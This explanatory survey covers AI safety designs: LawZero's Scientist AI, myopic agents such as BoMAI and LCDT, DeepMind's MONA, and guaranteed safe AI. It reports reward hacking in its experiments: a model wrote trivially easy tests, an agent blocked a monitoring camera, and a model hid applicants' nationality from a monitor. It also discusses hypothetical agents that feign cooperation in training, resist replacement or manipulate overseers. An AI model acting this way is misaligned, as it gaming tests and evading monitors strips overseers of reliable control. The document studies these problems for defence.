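It has two components. A world model generates causal theories that explain the data. An *inference machine*, a neural network, uses these theories to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true. Each theory's weight depends on how well it fits the data and how short its description is. Every extra bit of description halves the theory's initial weight, so a theory that needs ten extra bits to describe a hidden agenda starts with 1/1,024 of the weight it would have without them.

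The Scientist AI averages the predictions of all plausible theories instead of relying on one. Suppose two theories explain the data on a drug equally well, but one puts the chance of liver damage at 1 per cent and the other at 41 per cent. The Scientist AI would output 21 per cent. An ordinary network might rely on the first theory alone and output 1 per cent, which is below a safety limit of 5 per cent.

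It would also distinguish what people write from what is true. If a web page claims that a vitamin cures flu, the training data records only that someone made the claim. Whether the vitamin works is a separate, unobserved fact, and the system estimates its probability from all the evidence it has. This distinction is meant to stop the system from imitating human errors, lies and goals.

For a fixed set of data and initial weights, every consistent question has exactly one correct probability, so the system has no freedom to choose an answer based on its effects. Bengio and colleagues propose a training objective that only these probabilities fully satisfy, and expect a network to get closer to them as its developers use more computation. They describe this as a hard guarantee in the limit. However, any real system stops short of the limit, and even a correct probability is limited by the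 data. If the data contain no evidence that a chemical is toxic, the probability may understate the danger.

### A bound on dangerous predictors

Bengio founded LawZero to develop the idea. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that the organisation started in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. Its main theoretical result so far, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), concerns how likely training, before it reaches the limit, is to produce a predictor that hides dangers.

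In their design, a *guardrail* uses the predictor's own estimates to withhold any answer that would raise the risk of a specified harm too much. They call a predictor dangerous if, even with the guardrail, its answers would raise that risk beyond a set threshold compared with giving no answers. This could happen if the predictor underestimated the harm whenever the guardrail consulted it.

The training must be *consequence-invariant*, meaning it never favours a predictor because of what its answers would cause. The counterfactual oracle is scored against real events, but only when nobody has read its answer. The Scientist AI learns from a fixed dataset, so its answers can't affect its training. Developers also may not choose between versions by their accuracy after release, because a version whose forecasts were self-fulfilling would look the most accurate.

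Formally, if two futures share the same past and were equally likely in advance, swapping them must also swap a consequence-invariant predictor's answers. Suppose forecasts can push a number up or down, and the two directions are mirror images. A predictor that always pushes the number towards 5 violates the condition, because it would have to push equally hard towards −5. One that always pushes it towards 0 satisfies the condition, since 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the condition doesn't protect against such symmetric targets. They also require it only of the training process, since a partly trained predictor will almost certainly violate it.

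The theorem compares trained predictors with randomly initialised ones. Suppose we sort all predictors into narrow bands by their training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let C be the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band. Then

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that a trained predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million. The limit of C × R holds overall because it holds within each band, and every trained predictor falls into some band. The difficult part is showing that C and R are small.

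Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If each error had an independent probability of 1 per cent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They stress that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But if the errors aren't independent, R could be far larger. The same network makes all 10,000 judgements, so a single blind spot, such as treating flattery as harmless, could cause every error.

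They expect C to be small because training contains no signal that rewards harm. This argument is plausible, but it only addresses incentives, and training could still favour dangerous predictors by accident. Nobody can calculate C or R in practice. Experiments could show that a proposed value of R is too low by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find them would not prove that they are rare. Randomly initialised networks also hardly ever predict well, so the bands that matter most would be very hard to sample.

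The theorem also assumes that the guardrail would be adequate if the predictor were perfect. Checking each answer separately doesn't ensure this, because answers that are acceptable individually can be dangerous together. The theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse, agents built from the predictor, or interactions between several predictors.

The proposal need not reduce expressive power. Bengio and colleagues argue that one could, in principle, recover a language model's next-word predictions from a good Scientist AI, but they haven't verified this experimentally. They specify what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but don't give a complete algorithm for it, and they leave testing to future work. One LawZero study found that existing language models can recognise two kinds of noise added to their internal calculations. Since developers have used one kind in training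 and sometimes use the other afterwards, a model might be able to tell when it is in training. This is a reason to worry about current models, but it isn't evidence that a Scientist AI would work.

### Can a predictor guard an agent?

LawZero hopes to use the Scientist AI as a guardrail both for itself and for other companies' agents. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates the likely consequences, and the system allows the installation only if the risks are below fixed limits. The paper recommends adding controls that are partly independent of the predictor, so that safety doesn't depend on its estimates alone.

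*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) criticises the use of a trusted AI as a guardrail for an untrusted one. Its theorems show that a filter cannot reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful AI. Bengio and colleagues had already said in 2025 that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards. The critics reply that it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted system if the trusted one is that capable and probably costs about as much to run.

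One possible answer is that the two systems do different jobs. The predictor can estimate whether a patch is dangerous, but someone still has to write the patch. A sufficiently capable predictor could write it too, if a program repeatedly prompted it to predict what a good engineer would type next. But the program and predictor together would then be an agent that LawZero's theorem doesn't cover.

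## Myopic agents: restricting how far ahead a system is rewarded for planning

LawZero's predictor takes no actions, but many jobs need a system that acts. Another proposal is a *myopic agent*, which can act but has an objective that counts only the immediate or near-term results of each action. Suppose a trading agent's reward depends only on today's profit. A plan to take over the computer that calculates its profit would earn it nothing if the plan took a month to work. But the agent also has no reason to make a sound investment that pays off next year.

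In reinforcement learning, developers usually train an agent to maximise r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward for the current action, r₁ the reward for the next, and so on. The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of its full value, and with γ = 0 only the current reward counts. Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger's *Open Problems in Myopia* calls agents that ignore all later rewards "time-limited myopic", one of several kinds of myopic agent.

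### A short objective does not guarantee short-term goals

People use "myopic" for a training objective that counts only near-term rewards, for an agent whose goals concern only the near term, and for an agent that cannot think ahead. These need not go together. Developers control the training objective, but safety depends mostly on the trained agent's goals.

Suppose a company trains an assistant on one email at a time, and the reward is the customer's rating of that email. Training might produce an assistant that aims only for a good rating on the current email. It might also produce one that aims to stay in use for years, and writes good emails because the company would otherwise replace it. The two would behave alike until the second had a chance to secure its continued use by writing an email that would get a bad rating.

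A short objective doesn't prevent planning either. Suppose a chess program's reward for each move is a grandmaster's estimate of its chance of winning from there. Later moves don't affect that reward, but a program that looks ten moves ahead will find highly rated moves more often. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith argues that short training episodes can be designed to produce long-term planning. He thinks this, like training on long episodes, makes a model more likely to acquire goals that extend beyond the episode.

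Choosing between trained versions of a system by their later results can also reintroduce long-term incentives, and LawZero's design rules this out. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (Hubinger and Shimi, 2021) cites work by Krueger and colleagues showing that a discount factor of zero does not completely remove incentives to plan ahead.

### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes the design of BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent that could understand the distant future and still have no reason to influence it. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it displays text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. BoMAI tries to maximise its total reward for the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode, and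 any remaining steps earn nothing.

Suppose BoMAI could persuade the operator to give it control of a bank. The operator can't do this until the door opens, and by then BoMAI has received all its reward for that episode, so it has no incentive to seek control of the bank. This argument depends on the sealed room, because an agent with an internet connection might be able to seize control of its reward within a single episode.

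BoMAI considers many possible world models and acts on the most probable one. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead, and these episodes become rarer as BoMAI has less to learn from them. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, to within an arbitrarily small margin, provided that the models it considers include a correct model of the world and a correct model of the mentor.

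The argument about the door is about how BoMAI's rewards are produced, but BoMAI acts on what its world model predicts. One model might predict that BoMAI's reward is the number the operator types, and another that it is the number stored in the computer's memory. If nobody has altered the memory, both models fit the evidence equally well. But an agent that used the second model might try to trick the operator into having the memory altered after leaving the room.

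Cohen and colleagues therefore penalise models that use a lot of memory during an episode. BoMAI gives a model that needs ℓ memory cells an initial weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1 and a smaller β means a heavier penalty. The Scientist AI similarly gives less initial weight to theories with longer descriptions. The penalty doesn't apply to memory used between episodes, so a model can compute what happened outside after the episode ends, unless outside events affect the current rewards. In that case, the model has to track those events during the episode, as well as the room.

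A world model is *benign*, in the paper's terms, if the rewards it predicts do not depend on outside events caused by BoMAI's actions in the same episode. By the safety theorem, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

The theorem assumes that nobody tampers with the computer, and that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than a correct one. The second assumption is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Cohen and colleagues found that among the better programs on a public leaderboard of learning tasks, those for larger environments used more memory. The theorem also puts no limit on how long "eventually" is. Until then, they argue only informally that long before BoMAI knew enough to make elaborate plans for the outside world, it would learn that opening the door ends its rewards.

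Nobody could run BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives. Even if someone could, it would have an incentive to give answers that convince the operator, and these would be correct only to the extent that the operator can recognize errors. Cohen and colleagues suggest using a later episode to ask for the best argument against a proposal, so that operators gradually become better judges. This is a reasonable way to deal with errors that do no lasting damage, but operators who act on a convincing wrong answer may cause harm they can't undo.

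### Ignoring one's influence on other agents

BoMAI relies on walls and a door, whereas Hubinger and Shimi change the agent's decision rule. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent picks the action with the best expected effects. Their rule, LCDT ("Lonely CDT"), adds the assumption that the agent's action cannot influence any other agent's decisions or its own later ones. In a diagram of causes and effects, the agent deletes the last arrow on every path from its current choice to another decision, then replaces that decision with a fixed guess about what will happen.

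In one of their test problems, with numbers added here for illustration, an agent earns 1 point in each of nine rounds for matching a person's choice, which it knows in advance. Matching in the tenth round earns 100 points. In that round, the person copies the agent if it got all nine earlier rounds wrong, and otherwise picks one of two options at random. Under causal decision theory, the agent deliberately fails the first nine rounds and earns 100 points, because matching in those rounds would lead to only 9 + 50 = 59 points on average. An LCDT agent assumes that its early choices can't affect what the person does later, so it matches in all nine rounds.

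In another test, an agent doesn't know whether it is in training or in use. Betraying its overseer in training earns a small reward and ends the game, while betrayal in use earns a reward four times as large. An ordinary agent may cooperate in training so that it can betray people later. An LCDT agent ignores its effect on the overseer and betrays at once. Hubinger and Shimi want this result because it lets developers discover the problem during training.

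The rule makes an agent useless for many jobs. An LCDT agent has no reason to ask someone to open a door, because it assumes that asking won't change what the person does. Hubinger and Shimi therefore propose using LCDT agents mainly to simulate a careful human reasoner who can consult copies of themselves.

The rule also depends on a world model that labels every agent correctly. If the model represents a person as a collection of physical parts, none of which counts as an agent, an LCDT agent may deceive that person. The agent can still pursue some long-term plans that involve nobody else. For example, it might start building a paperclip factory because it expects to continue the work later.

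A commenter on the proposal pointed out that an LCDT agent can make inconsistent predictions. If it considers burning a kite that someone is flying, it has to predict both that the kite will be gone and that the person will probably go on steering it. Hubinger accepted this inconsistency because the agent would use the distorted model only to make decisions and could still learn from an accurate one. The commenter replied that such an agent might do people great harm for a tiny gain. Restricting a world model can remove a reason to manipulate people, but here it also removes some of the information the agent needs to avoid hurting them.

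### The case against myopic training

Giving a neural network a short training objective is far more practical than building BoMAI, but critics doubt that it makes the network safer. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued against it in 2020. His first objection is that if rewards can't depend on later events, someone has to do the extra work of judging each action in advance. The developers of AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, only had to specify what counts as winning. Ngo thinks having to understand the merits of each move before training would have set them back by years or decades.

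He also points out that a short objective can reward the same behaviour as a long one. Suppose a robot is two moves from its charger, reaching the charger earns 10 points, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. In ordinary training, the last move is worth 10 points and the one before it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. A supervisor who awards 9 points for the first move and 10 for the second can train the robot on each move separately without changing which behaviour is best.

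The conversion also works in reverse. If M(s, a) is the supervisor's approval of action a in state s, and s′ is the next state, then an ordinary agent with the reward

R = M(s, a) − γ × (highest approval available in s′)

has the same best behaviour as a myopic agent trained on M. For the robot, R is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 for the first move and 10 for the last, which was the original reward. Planning ahead is equally useful under both objectives, so Ngo sees no reason to expect the myopic one to produce an agent that doesn't plan.

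His last main argument is that judging actions in advance doesn't prevent manipulation. Suppose an AI writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and a supervisor rates each paragraph by predicting how the book will continue. If the planned book contains persuasive propaganda for AI, a supervisor who predicts it in detail may be persuaded by it and so approve the opening paragraph. But a supervisor who can't predict the book in that much detail may be unable to train the AI to write a good one.

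Defenders of myopic training concede that it may not produce an agent with short-term goals. Their main reply is that mistakes in approval are less dangerous than mistakes in reward. For example, an agent in a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. A person judging each move would not have approved. Ngo responds that for harder tasks, supervisors can judge an action only by predicting its consequences, which brings back the same mistakes. Defenders hope to make the supervisor more capable than the agent, for instance by giving human judges AI assistants.

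Ngo's conversion shows that a short objective offers no protection if the approvals match the values that ordinary training would have found. But a supervisor who doesn't see how a harmful plan would lead to high reward has no reason to rate its first steps that highly. As Ngo says, the conversion also assumes that the agent can't interfere with its own training. The case for myopic training is therefore strongest when an agent could corrupt the measurement of its later results.

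### MONA

In *MONA* (short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) test a method that targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through an unwanted strategy that needs at least two steps. For example, an agent might disable a sensor and then exploit the fact that it no longer works.

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximises the current reward plus the expected future rewards. MONA instead favours the action a that maximises

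rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a).

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is an overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still complete a long project if the overseer understands why each step helps.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA still finds a best strategy if the approval equals the expected future reward under the best possible strategy. If the approval reflects how well an expert would do from the next state onwards, the agent does at least as well as the expert. It can do better because it may find a better action than the expert's at each step.

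Another theorem determines which variables the agent has an incentive to control. In a diagram of causes and effects, the agent has this incentive for a variable exactly when a path of arrows leads from its action, through that variable, to something its objective includes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the action affects the next state, and through it all later states and rewards, so the agent has an incentive to control all of them. Under MONA, the objective includes only the immediate reward and the approval, so the agent has an incentive to control those two and the state that immediately results from its action, but no later state or reward.

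This leaves the agent with an incentive to mislead the overseer into approving its current action. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that a model might acquire a "character" that cheats even though its training doesn't reward cheating. An action might also earn approval for good reasons and happen to make later cheating possible. They consider this much less dangerous than a deliberate search for ways to cheat, but they could not prove that MONA rules out any particular class of cheating.

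### Writing tests that are easy to pass

In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another copy of the model, which didn't change during training, rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The program's reward was the share of the tests it passed, with a small penalty for length. The model could therefore cheat by writing correct tests that were too easy.

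Farquhar and colleagues trained the model on 649 problems and kept another 500 for evaluation. They ran each method ten times with the same rewards. The only difference was that ordinary training reinforced the choice of tests using both the tests' own rating and the program's reward, while MONA used only the rating. They told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at such problems to improve much.

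After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model was cheating heavily. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Its program returned the list unchanged and passed every test. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. Here the restriction improved the result the developers wanted, because the lost reward came from cheating.

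In an experiment with loan applications, ordinary training taught the model to pass on applicants' nationality in ways that a monitor missed, but training with MONA did not. The cheating returned when Farquhar and colleagues based MONA's approval on how well a fixed model completed the task after the agent's first step, because the agent learned to steer that model instead of its own later steps.

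This result shows why approval has to come from a prediction. Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by how safe they are. One of the safest is for overseers to approve an action only if it would help them finish the task themselves, but this excludes any plan they couldn't carry out. Overseers can allow more plans by estimating how useful the action would be to the agent. They could also ask a prediction market, but traders might notice that a hidden trick will raise the agent's reward and bid up the estimate without telling anyone. The least safe method is for the overseer to watch the real outcome and calculate approval from it, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

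### Blocking the camera

The Camera Dropbox experiment takes place in a simulated 4×4 grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per step, for up to 50 steps. The developers want only one box in the hole, so a camera watches the hole and ends the run when it sees a box go in. However, the agent can block the camera's view with a box and then push both boxes into the hole. The intended solution would earn 0.9 points if it took 10 steps, while cheating would earn 1.7 points if it took 30.

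Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead counted in the agent's training. The agent did not learn to cheat with a horizon of one step, which is MONA, but it did with longer horizons. The approval came from a strategy that solved the task perfectly with one box, so the overseer in effect already knew the best move in every position. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well. Even with large errors, the agent performed well without cheating at some horizons, but developers who don't know how many steps a cheat takes can't tell in advance which horizons are safe.

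The researchers also started MONA training with an agent that always cheated, and the agent unlearned the behaviour. This is good evidence that MONA changes what training reinforces, rather than merely keeping the agent from discovering how to cheat.

A real overseer's approval would not be perfect. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced perfect approval with a learned overseer made of two simple classifiers. One estimated the probability that an action was part of the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it was part of cheating. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities. The first two rows of the table come from data released by the original team, not from new training runs.

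| Training method | Cheated | Behaved as intended | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% | About 1 million |
| MONA, perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% | About 1 million |
| MONA, learned overseer (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

The agent with the learned overseer never cheated, but it also failed to do the task most of the time. It had about 1/650 as much training as the others, so the table can't show how much of its failure was due to the overseer. The absence of cheating is also weak evidence, because blocking the camera and then moving both boxes is harder than moving one, and an agent that rarely manages the easier task has little chance to learn the harder one. Heath says that longer training might produce either a competent agent or one that cheats. He also ran most settings only once, so chance may have affected the results.

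### What MONA gives up

MONA does not prevent cheating that takes a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer without solving the problem. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making steps small enough for the overseer to judge each one accurately. For a chatbot, a step might be one reply. But a very capable agent might do serious harm in one reply, and nobody knows how short its steps would have to be.

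MONA also excludes good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In the second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's 37th move looked like a blunder to top players, who recognised only after the game that it was brilliant. An overseer relying on their judgement would have disapproved of it, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned to play it. In Go, excluding such moves would only weaken the agent, because the rules define winning exactly and playing well can't be a form of cheating. When the reward only roughly measures what people want, a high-scoring move that people don't understand may be either a discovery or a cheat, and MONA excludes both. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the task needs such discoveries. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for later systems whose strategies people may be unable to evaluate. They did not recommend it for the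 systems of 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' cheating.

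## Guaranteed safe AI: world model, specification and verifier

MONA's overseer approves an action by predicting where it will lead. Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier to calculate the risk instead, using a mathematical model of the AI's surroundings. In the designs they call *guaranteed safe AI*, the AI can be as large and opaque as its developers like, but nothing it proposes takes effect until the verifier has shown that the risk of specified harms is low enough.

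Dalrymple and colleagues compare their aim with civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. They want the developers of dangerous AI systems to give a similar figure and to write out the assumptions behind it so that regulators and the public can dispute them.

### The form of the guarantee

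For each state and action, the world model gives the probabilities of what may happen next. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a controller in that model, such as the probability that it causes a blackout within a year. The verifier calculates this number or a limit on it. A typical guarantee is that

P(specified harm within time T) ≤ δ

under every set of probabilities that the world model allows.

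A model may allow more than one set because engineers can't always assign a probability to an event. They may know that a pump fails on one day in a thousand but have no idea how likely a person is to press a certain button. The model can then include both possibilities, that the person presses it and that they don't, without giving odds, and the verifier has to establish the limit for both. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour in this way. They doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both accurate and understandable, and point out that such a model would itself be an AGI.

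A guarantee can be false if the world model leaves out something that really happens. Including too many possibilities makes the model a relaxation, which can make the guarantee harder to prove but can't make it false.

### Grades of strength

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked, not by how easy it would be to build. The three scales are separate, so level 4 in one column is not equivalent to level 4 in another.

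| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Black-box simulator learned from data | Judgements of a pool of people | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against models that people made | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise | Tests filled in at random from a template |
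| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Logic in which neural networks represent some human concepts | Automated search for failures from outside the system |
| 5 | None, because the specification covers every possible world | Parts written by AI and audited by people | The same search, using the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Tests that would cover every input if they ran forever |
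| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains untested |
| 9 | | | Sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. At levels 6 and 7, the tests would eventually cover everything, but if they are stopped after a week, nobody knows how much they have missed. Level 9 is enough when the guarantee is a formal proof, since a few hundred lines of trusted code can check a proof too long for people to read.

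The highest grade of world model has the most limited uses because it includes no model of the surroundings, so we can verify only how a system's outputs depend on its inputs. For example, we can prove that a controller never orders more than a certain amount of electricity, but not that it will prevent blackouts. Level 4 is also limited, since even a perfect model of physics wouldn't tell us whether a molecule is toxic, which also depends on facts about human cells.

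Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers and other systems whose surroundings they know well. For more complicated settings, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write the world model as a program that people can read. One system can also combine a rigorous model of its sensors with a looser model of the people around it.

Specifications are hard to write because words like "harm" have no agreed formal definition. As a starting point, Dalrymple and colleagues propose that an action causes harm if its outcome is worse than some default and a different action would have led to a better outcome. Suppose we score outcomes from 0 to 1, and a drug leaves a patient at 0.5 when another drug would have left her at 0.9. Whoever sets the default can decide whether the prescription harmed her. It did if the default is 0.6, but not if it is 0.4, even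 though the better drug was available.

It can be easier to specify safety for a whole system than for its parts. Nobody has formally defined what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly, but "the car doesn't hit anyone" is fairly easy to formalise. Other specifications are simpler still. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that provably stop working outside a permitted area.

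### A battery controller

Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, applies the framework to electricity grids. Operators keep backup power stations running at part capacity in case supply or demand changes suddenly, and often waste renewable energy as a result. Dalrymple puts the cost of balancing Britain's grid at over £3 billion a year. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where he directed the Safeguarded AI programme, gave a higher figure of £7 billion for 2022/3 when it announced the programme's aims (ARIA, 2024). An AI could reduce this cost by better deciding when batteries charge and discharge. The specification might set a minimum voltage or a minimum number of minutes of backup power.

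Suppose that a battery supplies a small town. Every half-hour, an AI can buy up to 15 megawatt-hours (MWh) from the grid or sell up to 15 MWh to it, and the town uses between 0 and 12 MWh. The specification is that the battery holds at least 12 MWh at the end of every half-hour, which is enough to run the town for 30 minutes if the grid connection fails. While the connection works, the world model is a single equation:

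energy stored next = energy stored now + energy bought − energy sold − energy the town uses.

With 30 MWh in the battery and a high market price, the AI proposes to sell 10. If the town then used 12, only 8 would be left, so the verifier rejects the proposal. It approves a sale of 6, which leaves at least 12 however much the town uses. The controller will still have a safe action after this, because from 12 MWh it can buy 15 and finish the next half-hour with at least 15. So if the battery starts with at least 12 MWh, the controller will always meet the specification, even if the AI is badly trained or chooses trades to cause a blackout.

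A more realistic world model lets the town use more than 12 MWh in any half-hour, with a probability of at most one in a million. A year has 17,520 half-hours, so the probability that this happens at least once in a year is at most 17,520 ÷ 1,000,000, or about 1.8 per cent. This limit holds even if peaks in demand tend to come together. The guarantee then becomes that, under the world model, the probability of the reserve being too low at the end of at least one half-hour in the year is at most about 1.8 per cent.

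But our AI could still cause a fire by trading at the maximum rate through a hot afternoon and overloading the town's transformer. In 2025 a fire at an electrical substation closed Heathrow airport for a day, and according to Dalrymple, experts believe a transformer overheating from too much load may have contributed. Our world model doesn't include temperatures, so the specification can't rule out overheating, and the proof would be valid even if the transformer caught fire.

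Dalrymple's design includes a monitor that checks during operation whether the surroundings still match the model. Dalrymple and colleagues add a simple backup controller that takes over if the two no longer match, since switching off a power grid or a moving car may itself be dangerous. In the town, the monitor would detect people using 13 MWh in half an hour, but not the hot transformer, because the model doesn't include temperatures and so makes no predictions about them that the monitor could check.

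### More harms, harder proofs

The engineers could try to prevent the fire without modelling temperature by limiting every trade to 8 MWh, which is safe in any weather. But with this limit, the battery loses at least 4 MWh in every half-hour that the town uses 12 MWh. In the model, this can continue indefinitely, so no controller can meet the original specification. To guarantee both the reserve and the transformer's safety, the engineers need to know more, such as how quickly the transformer heats up and how long high demand can last.

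Each addition makes the model harder to verify. If we count stored energy in whole MWh from 0 to 100 and divide the transformer's temperature into 100 steps, one town has 10,100 possible states. Ten such towns that share a power line have about 10^40. Real temperatures vary continuously, so the proof must also allow for the error from dividing them into steps. A model with fewer, broader states is easier to verify, but as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, its predictions may be less accurate.

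*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes the same problem in methods that construct a controller from a model and a specification. The controllers are correct by design, but the methods need an explicit, finite model and an exhaustive search of it, which makes them impractical in open-ended settings. Delgrange proposes that agents learn a world model and keep measuring how far to trust each part of it. For example, a warehouse robot may predict that a shortcut is safe only because it has never seen the forklifts that use it. The verifier should mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has more data. The robot then gives up a faster route that may be safe in exchange for a guarantee on the routes it knows.

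### A language for continuous and random systems

Safeguarded AI, a programme with £59 million in funding, is trying to make richer models easier to reason about. In the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann calls for a common language in which people and AI systems can describe software, physical processes, random events and neural networks together. The language should allow systems with infinitely many states, including systems whose states can't be described by a fixed number of quantities. It should handle both known probabilities and possibilities with no assigned probabilities. It must also have enough structure for AI agents and human experts to reason about its models efficiently.

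Ammann is betting that category theory, a branch of mathematics about how things combine, can provide that structure. Engineers already draw circuits, flow charts and networks as diagrams of connected parts. If a single theory covers all of these, a proof about a whole system could use proofs about its parts. For the ten towns, a verifier would prove something about each town separately, together with a limit on what each may draw from the shared line, instead of searching 10^40 combined states. This works only if such limits can capture how the towns affect one another.

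The thesis also relies on certificates, including a kind called a *supermartingale* that suits continuous and random systems. Suppose we can give every state a danger score that is never negative, is at least 1 wherever the specified harm has occurred, and on average never rises from one step to the next. If the starting state scores 0.001, the probability of ever reaching the harm is at most 0.001. This is because, if we stop the system as soon as the harm occurs and that happens with probability p, the average final score is at least p. That average can't exceed the starting score, so p is at most 0.001.

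This argument doesn't list any states or follow the system through time. A neural network can learn the danger score by trial and error, but the verifier has to confirm that the score never rises on average from any state, which means proving a property of a neural network over a continuous range of inputs. That is much easier than analysing every possible future, but verifiers for neural networks already run out of time on problems of this kind.

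A more expressive language can't fully remove the trade-off between expressive power and provable guarantees. If it can describe arbitrary programs, no algorithm can settle every question about its models. Efficient reasoning then requires either restricted languages within it or certificates that someone has found. A common language would still let engineers use a restricted language for each part of a system and then combine the results.

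ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 projects, seven of them now closed, on the theory behind this language. Together they are supposed to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the language. One project, at the University of Birmingham, works on supermartingale certificates for specifications in temporal logic.

As AI agents take over more of the proving, people will mostly need to check specifications and assumptions. Ammann therefore also wants tools that point out hidden assumptions and unusual cases to a model's reviewers. In the town, such a tool might prompt reviewers to check what happens to the transformer on a hot day.

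### Can a proof about a model cover the world?

Critics of the framework agree that verification works on mathematical descriptions but doubt that it can provide strong guarantees about physical events. Engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. This protected the mission against certain bugs, but it didn't guarantee that the rover would land safely or that every transistor in its computer would work. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and in one analysis, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk. Self-driving cars also lack proofs that they won't crash.

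Defenders reply that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that only puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the temperature. They also argue that certainty and a mere estimate aren't the only options, since one can prove a bound on a probability. These are good answers to the claim that guarantees about the world are impossible in principle. But someone still has to establish that the temperature stays below 50 degrees, and the evidence for that comes from measurement and experience, which a proof can't strengthen.

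The disagreement is sharpest over biology. Critics argue that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated. Defenders propose proving something narrower. A virus can't infect people if none of its proteins can get it into a human cell, so one could check each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells. This would require modeling only a tiny patch of cell membrane.

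Defenders admit that this check is beyond current methods and would block some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. It also covers only infection, but a DNA sequence can do harm in other ways, such as by coding for a toxin. Still, the proposal shows how a cruder model can replace an impossible simulation, though it would reject some safe sequences and miss some dangerous ones.

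Society is harder to model than biology. A chatbot's reply may end up in a private email or a political speech, so it isn't clear whose minds a model of misinformation should include. A true statement can also mislead people when taken out of context. The framework's defenders largely concede this. They don't recommend the framework for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended, or for problems that depend on particular people's decisions.

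Even with the right rules, a simulation needs data about its starting conditions. Critics cite a project in which Google scientists and their colleagues spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Defenders reply that only exact predictions need complete data, and that a model can allow for every starting condition consistent with what we know. The battery's verifier does this when it allows for the town using anything from 0 to 12 MWh. But the method is useful only if the range is narrow enough. If we know nothing about a patient's health, the model must include patients whom almost any drug would kill, and the verifier will reject every drug. One critic considers it absurd to expect useful models of this kind for human psychology, and defenders have not produced one.

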